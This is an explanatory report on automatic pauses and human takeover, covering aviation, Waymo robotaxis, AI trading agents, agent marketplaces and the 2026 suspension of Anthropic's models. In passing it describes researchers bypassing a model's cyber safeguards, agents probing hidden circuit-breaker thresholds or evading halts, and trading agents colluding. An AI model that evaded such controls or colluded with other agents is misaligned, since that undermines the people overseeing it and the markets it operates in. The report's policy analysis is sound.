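| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
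| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

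The crew had much less than four minutes to recover the aircraft. The BEA found that within the first minute, the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. By about two minutes after the disconnection, only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered it.

The pilots' training had not prepared them for this. Both copilots had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the many messages that now appeared on the cockpit screens. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning would sound. They had no training in flying by hand at cruising height, where the margin before a stall is much smaller.

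The screens listed the consequences of the fault, such as the loss of the autopilot, but showed no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable, although the computers had detected this. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, then stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again.

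The copilots told the captain they had lost control and tried everything. They could not explain what had happened because they did not know, and the captain did not recognise the stall either.

The investigators did not think the crew of flight 447 was unusually easy to surprise. Crews who lost their airspeed readings on earlier flights had often doubted the stall warning too, and had not used the emergency procedure. Those flights did not crash, so a poor handover is not always fatal. On flight 447, the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The aircraft would probably have stayed close to level for that long if the copilot had made only small corrections.

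### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have studied handovers far more often in cars than in aircraft. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. In a typical study, the car drives itself until an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

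Average takeover times ranged from 0.87 seconds, in an experiment that required drivers to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, in one that gave them a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took over sooner if the situation was urgent, if the alarm used sound or vibration, or if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower if they were using a handheld device or looking at something other than the road. Age made no consistent difference.

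Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review, which found that drivers given 3 seconds to respond took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those given 7 seconds took over after 3.04 seconds. Drivers seem to use some of the extra time, so these averages don't show how long they need.

Taking over quickly is also different from taking over well. A driver who grabs the wheel and swerves into another car has a short takeover time. The copilot on flight 447 took the controls almost at once, so that handover would also rate as excellent if judged by speed alone. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, stressed in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it measured the speed of takeovers and not their quality. They also warned that averages hide drivers who take much longer, and that collisions are the exceptional cases.

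Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average to retake control, but 1 percent need more than 7. A 7-second warning is more than twice the average, but it would be too short in 10,000 of every million handovers. More recent research therefore closely examines how much drivers differ, since a car has to give its slower drivers enough time too.

Longer warnings seem to improve the quality of takeovers. A review of 11 studies found that drivers given more time took over later but drove better afterwards, and that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Another review suggested a warning of 10 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 330 metres. These figures are for hazards that a driver can recognise by looking at the road. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is likely to take much longer.

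### Vehicles that stop themselves

If nobody takes over, a vehicle can bring itself to a stop. A car might slow down, switch on its hazard lights and pull over to the side of the road, so nobody has to take the wheel within seconds. Engineers call the resulting safe state a minimal risk condition.

But stopping is safe only in a suitable place. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a minimal risk condition should have to meet a minimum standard. In the industry's classification, a Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, while a Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith would class a car as Level 3 if it simply waits for help in a traffic lane where a human driver would not stop.

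The number of stopped vehicles matters as well. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can block a city's ambulances.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

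In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops in which, for at least two minutes, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

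Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, or one for every 11 or 12 of those cars if none had to help cars in other cities. That may be enough when cars rarely request help at the same time, but during the power cut, hundreds of cars had the same reason to request it within a few hours.

According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The 96 percent figure is only mildly reassuring, because a car that eventually drives away may already have blocked a fire engine. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

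Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its staff told the city that they had not stopped sooner partly because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

Some robotaxis blocked others, so remote workers may have needed to free them in a particular order. Smith suggested that treating each car as a separate case makes this difficult, and that sorting requests poorly can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire, when a city most needs clear roads.

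### How long the queue takes

The same problem can arise with any large group of automated systems. Suppose an automatic rule pauses 1,000 AI agents, and a person must review each one before it restarts. If 20 reviewers each need 5 minutes per agent, the reviews take 1,000 × 5 / 20 = 250 minutes, or just over four hours. The average agent waits about two hours.

If the pause lasts 30 minutes, the reviewers can check only 120 agents. The other 880 must either restart without a review or stay stopped. To check all 1,000, each of the 20 reviewers would have only 36 seconds per agent, which is probably too little to notice anything subtle. Even 5 minutes may be too short, since the operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a single plant.

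| Arrangement | Time to review 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 5 minutes each | 250 minutes |
| 40 reviewers, 5 minutes each | 125 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, 2 minutes each | 100 minutes |
| One decision covers 900 agents, and 20 reviewers spend 5 minutes on each of the rest | 25 minutes, plus the time for the shared decision |

Making one decision for all similar cases saves the most time here, but a mistake in that decision affects 900 agents at once. Reviewers would first need good evidence that all 900 had stopped for the same reason.

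The queue may also keep growing. Twenty reviewers can clear four agents a minute, so if five more pause every minute, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. In San Francisco, stopped cars added to the congestion for other cars, so slow answers may have led to more requests.

### When trained people do not stop

Even people who are trained and ready sometimes don't stop when they should. Pilots approaching a runway are supposed to abandon the landing if the aircraft is not stable by a set height, for example because it is too fast or too high. They then climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to a project by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit.

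Most of those landings end safely, which probably makes the rule seem less important each time. Some crews may be right to continue, since the deviation can be small and a go-around has its own risks. But a threshold that people ignore 97 percent of the time provides little protection. Crews also have to apply it when they are busy and the flight is almost over, which is a bad time to reconsider.

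An automatic pause starts without a person's decision, so it avoids this problem at first. The problem can return when someone has to decide whether to restart the system. A manager whose project is nearly finished may have similar reasons to continue as a pilot close to the runway.

### Making the handover work

Practice is the most obvious remedy, and the driving studies support it, since people took over faster after doing it once. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the system by hand for a short time each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical.

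Practice helps less if people always know what is coming. The BEA found that scripted exercises could not recreate the surprise of a real failure or the variety of ways airspeed readings can fail. Drills should therefore sometimes come without warning and involve unfamiliar symptoms. People cannot rehearse faults that no one has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

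People can also agree in advance on a default that takes effect before anyone fully understands the problem. In the queue example, the default might be to keep unreviewed agents paused if waiting does no harm, and otherwise to let them resume only their safest tasks. This could make a four-hour queue tolerable, provided someone has worked out beforehand which tasks are safe.

A default that people must remember can still fail. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the crew of flight 447 did not connect it with what they were seeing. Waymo has made one of its defaults automatic. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now instruct all its cars to cross dark junctions without asking for help during a regional power cut. This should keep many requests out of the queue.

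A default covers only the situations its designers expected. In November 2026 Waymo again paused its San Francisco service, this time because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

In a staged handover, the machine keeps doing part of the work while a person gets ready. The driving experiment with a 60-second countdown worked this way, but the crew of flight 447 had to fly by hand as soon as the autopilot disconnected. A fleet can be handed over in stages too. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to their depots in waves. Returning systems to service in small groups would shorten the queue for reviewers and help avoid overload at the restart. But a staged handover is possible only if the machine can still do part of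 its job safely.

People also take over faster if they can see at once what has changed. When the captain of flight 447 returned, a useful summary would have been "The airspeed readings failed 97 seconds ago, and the aircraft has since climbed 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled." For a paused AI agent, the summary could list what the agent has done, what it was about to do, what triggered the pause and what will happen if nobody acts.

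A summary can mislead people if it relies on the system that has just failed. On flight 447, guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared several times, and at a critical moment they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. The BEA thought the copilot might have followed them. A summary is therefore safer if it shows which measurements are still reliable before it recommends an action.

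## Could automatic pauses keep a crisis driven by AI within human decision time?

Automatic pauses could probably give people enough time to make decisions during an AI-driven crisis on an exchange or another marketplace that one operator can stop. They are much less promising against cyberattacks and military escalation, because nobody can stop both sides at once and whoever stops first may lose. Most proposals for pausing AI agents are untested, and the others have been tested only in simulations.

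An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as trading, making payments or changing software, with little step-by-step human direction. If many agents respond to the same news in the same way, a panic that once took days could be over in minutes. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent did what its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also warned that trading agents might collude and make markets less liquid.

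Agents with this much freedom are still rare in finance. In a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's conduct regulator published in October, 80 percent of firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them.

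### A model of a faster run

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) modelled a crisis as a choice that many investors face at the same moment, some of them AI systems and the rest people. After a shock, each investor must either run, by selling or withdrawing money, or stay, without seeing what the others will do. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run is larger than the financial system can withstand.

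An investor who runs neither gains nor loses anything. An investor who stays pays a cost, *c*, and receives a return, *b*, only if there is no crisis. Staying is worthwhile if the chance of avoiding a crisis is greater than *c/b*. For example, if staying costs $4 and may return $10, it is worthwhile if that chance is above 40 percent.

AI investors always get out in time if they run, while people succeed only with probability *p*. If *μ* is the share of investors that are AI, a crisis happens whenever the share of exits the system can withstand is below

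θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The term in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. Suppose *c/b* is 40 percent and people who run get out half the time.

| Share of investors that are AI | The system fails if it cannot withstand exits by |
|---|---|
| None | 20% of investors |
| Half | 30% of investors |
| All | 40% of investors |

A financial system that can withstand withdrawals by 25 percent of its investors would survive if all its investors were human, but not if half were AI. When people try to withdraw their money and fail, it stays in the system. AI investors succeed in withdrawing theirs, so the same fear does more damage, and everyone who expects this has more reason to withdraw.

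AI affects runs through information as well as speed. Better information makes runs closer to all-or-nothing, because fewer investors flee a sound system by mistake but nearly all flee a weak one. Shared information also helps investors act together. If they all trust the same signal more than their own research, each has to guess how the others will respond to it, and either calm or panic can become self-fulfilling.

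AI investors may rely heavily on the same signals, because financial firms buy data from the same few companies and may build on similar models. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. This is plausible, but it is their judgement rather than a result of the model, which does not represent how long a crisis takes. They also expect AI to absorb small shocks, so markets may seem calmer on ordinary days. Officials would then have few halts to learn from before a severe crisis.

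The formula offers some support for slowing AI investors down. If a rule made them no better than people at getting out in time, the threshold in the example would fall back to 20 percent. But the model doesn't include a halt, so it can't show whether investors would run early to avoid it.

### Answering at machine speed

The main remedy Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) propose in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* is to make the authorities faster. Central banks and regulators would have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms. A regulator's system could query each bank's system about how it would respond to a fall in prices, combine the answers, and repeat the process until it was clear where the responses led.

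Central banks would also commit to lending automatically when market indicators reached preset levels. For example, if a bond's price fell by 10 percent in an hour, banks might immediately be able to borrow $90 against every $100 of those bonds. The $10 difference would protect the central bank if the price fell further.

A central bank's promise to lend automatically might prevent a run as well as limit its damage. An AI trader that predicts the central bank will step in after a 10 percent fall has little reason to adopt a strategy that pays only after a 30 percent fall. If it predicts that the central bank will act too slowly, it has more reason to run. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore argue that waiting for an official to approve each loan could make a crisis worse.

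Automatic lending responds at machine speed and lets automated systems keep running, while a pause slows them so that people can respond. Expecting a loan also gives investors a reason to stay, whereas expecting a halt can give them a reason to sell early.

But lending helps only if firms are short of cash. If the bonds in the example are really worth $60, the central bank has lent $90 against them and could lose $30. An automatic rule may be unable to distinguish a temporary panic from a real loss, and AI traders might learn to push prices down far enough to trigger the loans. Lending also doesn't correct a faulty AI model that keeps selling.

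Automatic loans could let sound firms meet margin calls during a halt, while people use the time to find out what went wrong.

Danielsson and Uthemann are sceptical of halts. They accept that circuit breakers have contained volatility from high-frequency trading, but think AI traders might anticipate a halt and get around it by trading in several markets. They don't test this, but the concern is reasonable because human traders already sell before a halt or move to markets that are still open.

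### Halting a market because of faulty AI

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* whether markets need new guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. She also asked whether AI agents' goals could include public policy objectives, such as keeping markets stable.

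Market-wide halts already cover some of these cases, because a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops trading whatever caused it. A special halt for faulty AI would be useful mainly if it could act earlier or stop only the faulty models. To do that, an exchange would have to know which model had placed which orders. If it knew that agents using one model had placed most of the sell orders in the past minute, it could suspend those agents and let everyone else trade. Without that information, it would probably have to stop the whole market.

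Breeden cited experiments that could help answer her question. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, launched them in June with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank. In the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers compare the agents' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to study what makes the agents act alike, how stress amplifies their behaviour and which interventions change it. The BIS's announcement of the project included no results.

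The closest test so far is Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which a fake headline crashed the market without triggering the US pause for single shares. Each agent took about four minutes to decide, so the sales were spread over that period. The five-minute average price that sets the limits fell along with the current price, so the share never stayed at the edge of its band long enough to trigger the pause.

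A simple rule outside the language models worked much better. It froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually far within a minute. With this rule, the average maximum fall after the fake headline was 1.1 percent instead of about 9.6 percent. Ten minutes might also be long enough for a person to check whether the headline was true.

Even without a shock, the rule started an average of 2.4 times an hour with 400 agents that followed one of the models. This could freeze the agents for about 24 minutes in an average hour. A less sensitive threshold reduced the average to 1.5 starts an hour.

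The agents' behavior at their loss limits mattered even more. If they stopped trading after losing 3 percent, they no longer made a crash worse. If they sold at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents to their limits. Portfolio insurance produced a similar feedback loop in 1987.

Making the agents less alike helped up to a point. When they made decisions at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but still in 97 percent of runs with 600.

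These results support putting a fast, simple stop outside the AI model, but they may overstate how well it works. The simulated market always contains traders who buy when the price falls below a known true value. In a real crisis nobody knows that value, and buyers may stay away.

### Pauses for agent marketplaces

Agents may soon trade with one another outside financial markets, buying data, computing power or help with a task. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that this trading should happen in controlled markets, with monitored gates between those markets and the outside world. Their main concern is that groups of agents could gain dangerous abilities that no single agent has.

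Their circuit breakers would watch for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The response would depend on how serious the problem was:

1. **Higher transaction costs** for very active agents or one part of the market.
2. **Rate limits** on how many requests those agents may send.
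3. **A full pause** of all non-essential activity in the system.

Suppose each request normally costs a hundredth of a cent and the first step raises this to one cent. An agent that sends 10,000 requests an hour would pay $100 instead of $1, while one that sends ten would pay 10 cents. The higher price might stop agents from flooding the market with cheap requests. It would do little in a panic, because an agent trying to save $1 million would still pay $100. A rate limit is more dependable in that case.

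After a halt, the agent market would fully restart only once somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. US stock markets restart after a set time, so trading may resume before people understand what happened. The agent market would avoid that risk but could stay shut for a long time. Its designers would also have to decide in advance which activity is essential, such as an agent ordering medicine for a hospital.

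In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider agents that shop for insurance or energy for households. If one company cuts its price slightly, thousands of agents may switch to it at once. The company raises its price in response, the agents all move to the next cheapest company, and the cycle repeats.

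Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. Monitoring all agents together would detect mass switching and trigger rate limits or pauses. They also suggest a waiting period before important deals become final, so that people can cancel mistakes.

One proposal for breakers that protect a shared resource is to keep the trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. Secrecy should weaken the rush to act before the threshold is reached, but agents could find a hidden threshold by running many small tests, so an operator might have to keep changing it.

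Limits on each agent are also easy to evade if its owner can create more agents. Reid and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. A rate limit therefore needs to apply to the owner. A stop also has to reach any work an agent has passed to others, or that work will continue after the agent has paused.

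| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automatic order freeze outside the AI model | Worked in Wang and Saxena's simulated market |
| Existing US pause for single shares | Did not start after the fake headline in the same simulation |
| Interventions in Project Logos | Experiments announced in June 2026 without results |
| Market-wide halt for faulty AI | A question that Breeden raised |
| Automatic central bank lending | Proposed, with support from a theoretical model |
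| Tiered circuit breakers for agent markets | Proposed |
| Mandatory delays and population-wide monitoring | Proposed |

### One agent market, minute by minute

The time condition shows how these proposals might work together. Imagine an online marketplace where AI agents choose electricity suppliers for households. One supplier mistakenly advertises half its intended price, and households begin switching to it at a rate of 1,000 a minute. The supplier can take on 30,000 new customers before its losses make it insolvent. All the numbers are hypothetical.

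- **H** is 30 minutes, when the 30,000th household switches.
- **D** is 2 minutes, because the marketplace's computers notice the unusual switching rate.
- **S** is 1 minute, the time needed to stop new contracts.
- **U** is 90 minutes, in which staff at the supplier, the marketplace and the regulator find the mistake, confer and withdraw the offer.

Without a pause, people decide at minute 92, more than an hour too late. With an automatic pause, switching stops at minute 3, after 3,000 households have moved. If the pause lasts 90 minutes, people reach their decision just before it ends.

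A rate limit may work instead of a full pause. The supplier can still take 27,000 customers between minutes 3 and 92, or about 300 a minute. A limit at that level would be just enough, and households could keep switching for ordinary reasons.

If agents keep switching 400 households a minute to the supplier through other websites during the pause, the supplier reaches its limit at about minute 70, before the meeting ends. The pause works only if it covers at least 70 percent of the switching. Reid and colleagues warn that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and the platforms have no shared procedure for doing so.

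A mandatory waiting period is another option. If every contract becomes final two hours after the agent chooses it, the 30,000th becomes final at minute 150. People can cancel them all at minute 92 without an automatic pause.

| Arrangement | Supplier becomes insolvent at minute | People decide at minute | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 30 | 92 | No |
| 90-minute pause that covers every website | 120 | 92 | Yes |
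| Rate limit of 300 households a minute | 93 | 92 | Barely |
| 90-minute pause, but 400 households a minute switch elsewhere | About 70 | 92 | No |
| Two-hour wait before contracts become final | 150 | 92 | Yes |

The waiting period also works best if agents act faster. If 10,000 households switched every minute, the supplier would reach its limit at minute 3, just as the automatic pause took effect. With the two-hour wait, the last of those contracts would become final at minute 123, which still leaves people half an hour to spare. The wait must come just before the irreversible step, and every website must apply it.

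A two-hour delay is trivial for a household changing its electricity supplier but could be very expensive for someone trying to sell shares in a falling market. Financial markets therefore need shorter pauses and better triggers.

### Markets and payments

A pause works best when one institution can stop everyone, the trigger is easy to measure, stopping does little harm and no rival gains by continuing. Share trading meets these conditions better than payments, cyberattacks or war.

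| | Can one venue stop everyone? | Is there a measurable trigger? | Is stopping cheap? | Does a rival gain by continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Yes, within one country | Yes, prices and orders | Usually, for a few minutes | Sometimes, if venues abroad stay open |
| Payments | Partly | Yes, the amount and speed of transfers | No, unless the stop is selective | Sometimes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Sometimes | Only with good backups | Yes, the attacker |
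| Military escalation | No | Rarely one that both sides accept | No | Often |

A long halt in payments would stop people from buying food or receiving their wages. Pausing only AI agents' payments would do less harm, and card networks are developing the means to do this. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved see that an agent made a purchase. A network could use this information to choose which payments to pause, which would avoid much of the difficulty that stock exchanges have in telling automated orders from human ones.

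Payments already have some limits that don't depend on an AI model's judgement. Wang and Saxena point out that an agent tricked into making a bad payment still faces transaction limits and fraud checks. Cryptocurrencies are harder to pause because transfers are final, often within seconds, and many networks have no central operator.

Bank deposits are a harder case. If agents move savings whenever they find a better rate or read a worrying rumour, they could drain a bank overnight. Delaying large withdrawals would give officials time to check the rumour. But if depositors expected a delay, they might withdraw sooner, as investors in US money market funds did in March 2020. A short delay that always applies to large transfers by agents may be safer than one that begins in a crisis, because nobody can avoid it by withdrawing early.

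### Cyberattacks

A defender can isolate its own network but can't stop the attacker. Software might disconnect a laptop within a minute of detecting that the laptop was encrypting thousands of files. If the attacker needed 20 minutes to reach the company's backups from that laptop, disconnecting it would protect the backups while staff investigated. The attacker could still continue through another account or attack another company.

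An attacker may also want the system to stop. If a bank disconnects its payment system whenever it detects a suspicious pattern, an attacker can stop the bank's payments by imitating that pattern. Automatic isolation therefore makes more sense for one laptop than for a system that millions of customers depend on.

Breeden said cyberattacks were her most immediate concern about AI and financial stability. She cited the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had found a sharp improvement in AI agents' ability to carry them out. AI is also finding many flaws for defenders to fix, but attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. A company that installs the fix immediately risks an outage, but pausing for a week to test it leaves the company exposed and may give attackers more time.

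Better backups could make it more practical for a firm to isolate its systems during an attack. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate systems ready to take over, or be able to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch. She also suggested that one institution might take over another's basic functions during an attack. If customers can still make payments through a second bank, the first can stay disconnected long enough to find the intruder.

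Disconnecting works poorly if the same attack hits many banks at once. Several banks might each sensibly disconnect and together leave customers with no way to pay. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption as more likely and to strengthen how they coordinate a response. Better coordination can shorten the time defenders need to agree on what to do, although it can't pause the attacker.

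### Flash wars

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons start or escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Two countries might each deploy systems that respond to threats within seconds and keep their software secret, so neither could test how the systems would interact. If one system fired because it malfunctioned or misread a movement, the other could fire back and the exchange could spread.

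The argument draws on the flash crash of 2010, when an exchange could pause trading and officials could cancel the worst trades afterwards. Scharre argues that war has no outside authority that can order a pause. Nobody can undo a missile strike either. Even if both governments wanted to pause, each would worry that the other had kept firing. They might also disagree about what had happened, so they would have no measurement they both trusted to trigger a pause.

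The risk that a crisis will move too fast for people to decide what to do depends on the weapons involved. Ships and ground forces often need hours to move, which leaves time for people to intervene. The danger seems greater in cyberspace, in missile defence, and where large numbers of armed drones operate close together.

An exchange of fire doesn't have to become a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at a late stage. Nobody had been on board the drone, but a person still had to decide how to respond. An automatic response might have removed the chance to call off the strike.

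The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline reduces the time leaders need to understand and confer, but it doesn't stop weapons while they talk. It also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

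Governments can agree in peacetime on how their forces should behave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, and in 2021 Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar one for autonomous systems. It might require armed drones to keep away from the other side's ships. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would need 15 minutes to reach a ship 50 kilometres away, which would give the ship's crew some time to ask what the drone is doing.

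Distance therefore works like a mandatory delay, and each side can see whether the other is keeping its distance. Limits on software are much harder to check, since a country could change the code after an inspection. A country can still adopt some limits without its rival's agreement. For example, it could allow an automated weapon to shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to approve any attack on the ship that launched them.

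In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike an automatic pause, which takes effect only when something triggers it, this rule requires human approval every time, which suits a decision that nobody can reverse. A country that can still retaliate after an attack, for instance from submarines at sea, has less need to decide quickly.

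Requiring a human decision to launch nuclear weapons protects only the last step. Automated systems could still escalate a conventional conflict until leaders believed a nuclear attack was coming. Those leaders might then have only minutes to decide, relying on warning systems that can be wrong. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. He had good reasons for doubt, including how few missiles the system showed, but he could not be certain.

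## Who may stop AI systems, and why might the stop not hold?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can usually switch it off, but few laws specify who else may order a stop, what evidence they need, or when service may resume. A stop may not hold because other companies control parts of the system, copies run elsewhere, or hospitals and banks cannot work for long without the system. When the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls, which were not designed for that purpose.

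### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

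A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Rozenshtein thought the department was most likely relying on export regulations that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

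The regulations fit this case poorly. Someone who uses Fable sends it questions and receives answers, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to such use. The regulations also do not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review.

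The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that this could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in later tests, every other model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government never published evidence against it.

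It took hours to stop the models but 18 days to agree to restart them. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about weaknesses in its safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

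Nobody had written terms for a restart beforehand, so the company and the government negotiated them while customers went without the models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, noted that officials had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The task force that investigated the 1987 stock market crash had argued for planned trading halts for much the same reason. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a new agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for that purpose.

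### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Oren Perez uses the June episode to argue that having a working off switch settles only one of four questions.

| Perez's dimension | Question | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people stop, how quickly and with what side effects? | Anthropic could cut off everyone within hours, but could not cut off only foreigners |
| Interruption authority | Who may order a stop, and who may contest it? | The Commerce Department used export controls on an unpublished legal basis |
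| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | The government acted on a bypass whose seriousness Anthropic disputed |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | The two sides had no agreed judge of the model's safety |

Perez took about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 percent of the analyzed cases, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked legal authority, meaning that somebody could have intervened but nobody had a clear right to. Cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

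Two language models from different companies classified the incidents independently, following rules that Perez set in advance. This makes the method consistent and guards against one model's quirks. But both models may make the same mistake, especially if they read the same incomplete news story. For example, if a story omits that a company quietly switched its system off, both may record that no stop occurred. Whether someone could have stopped a system is even harder to classify, because it concerns something that did not happen.

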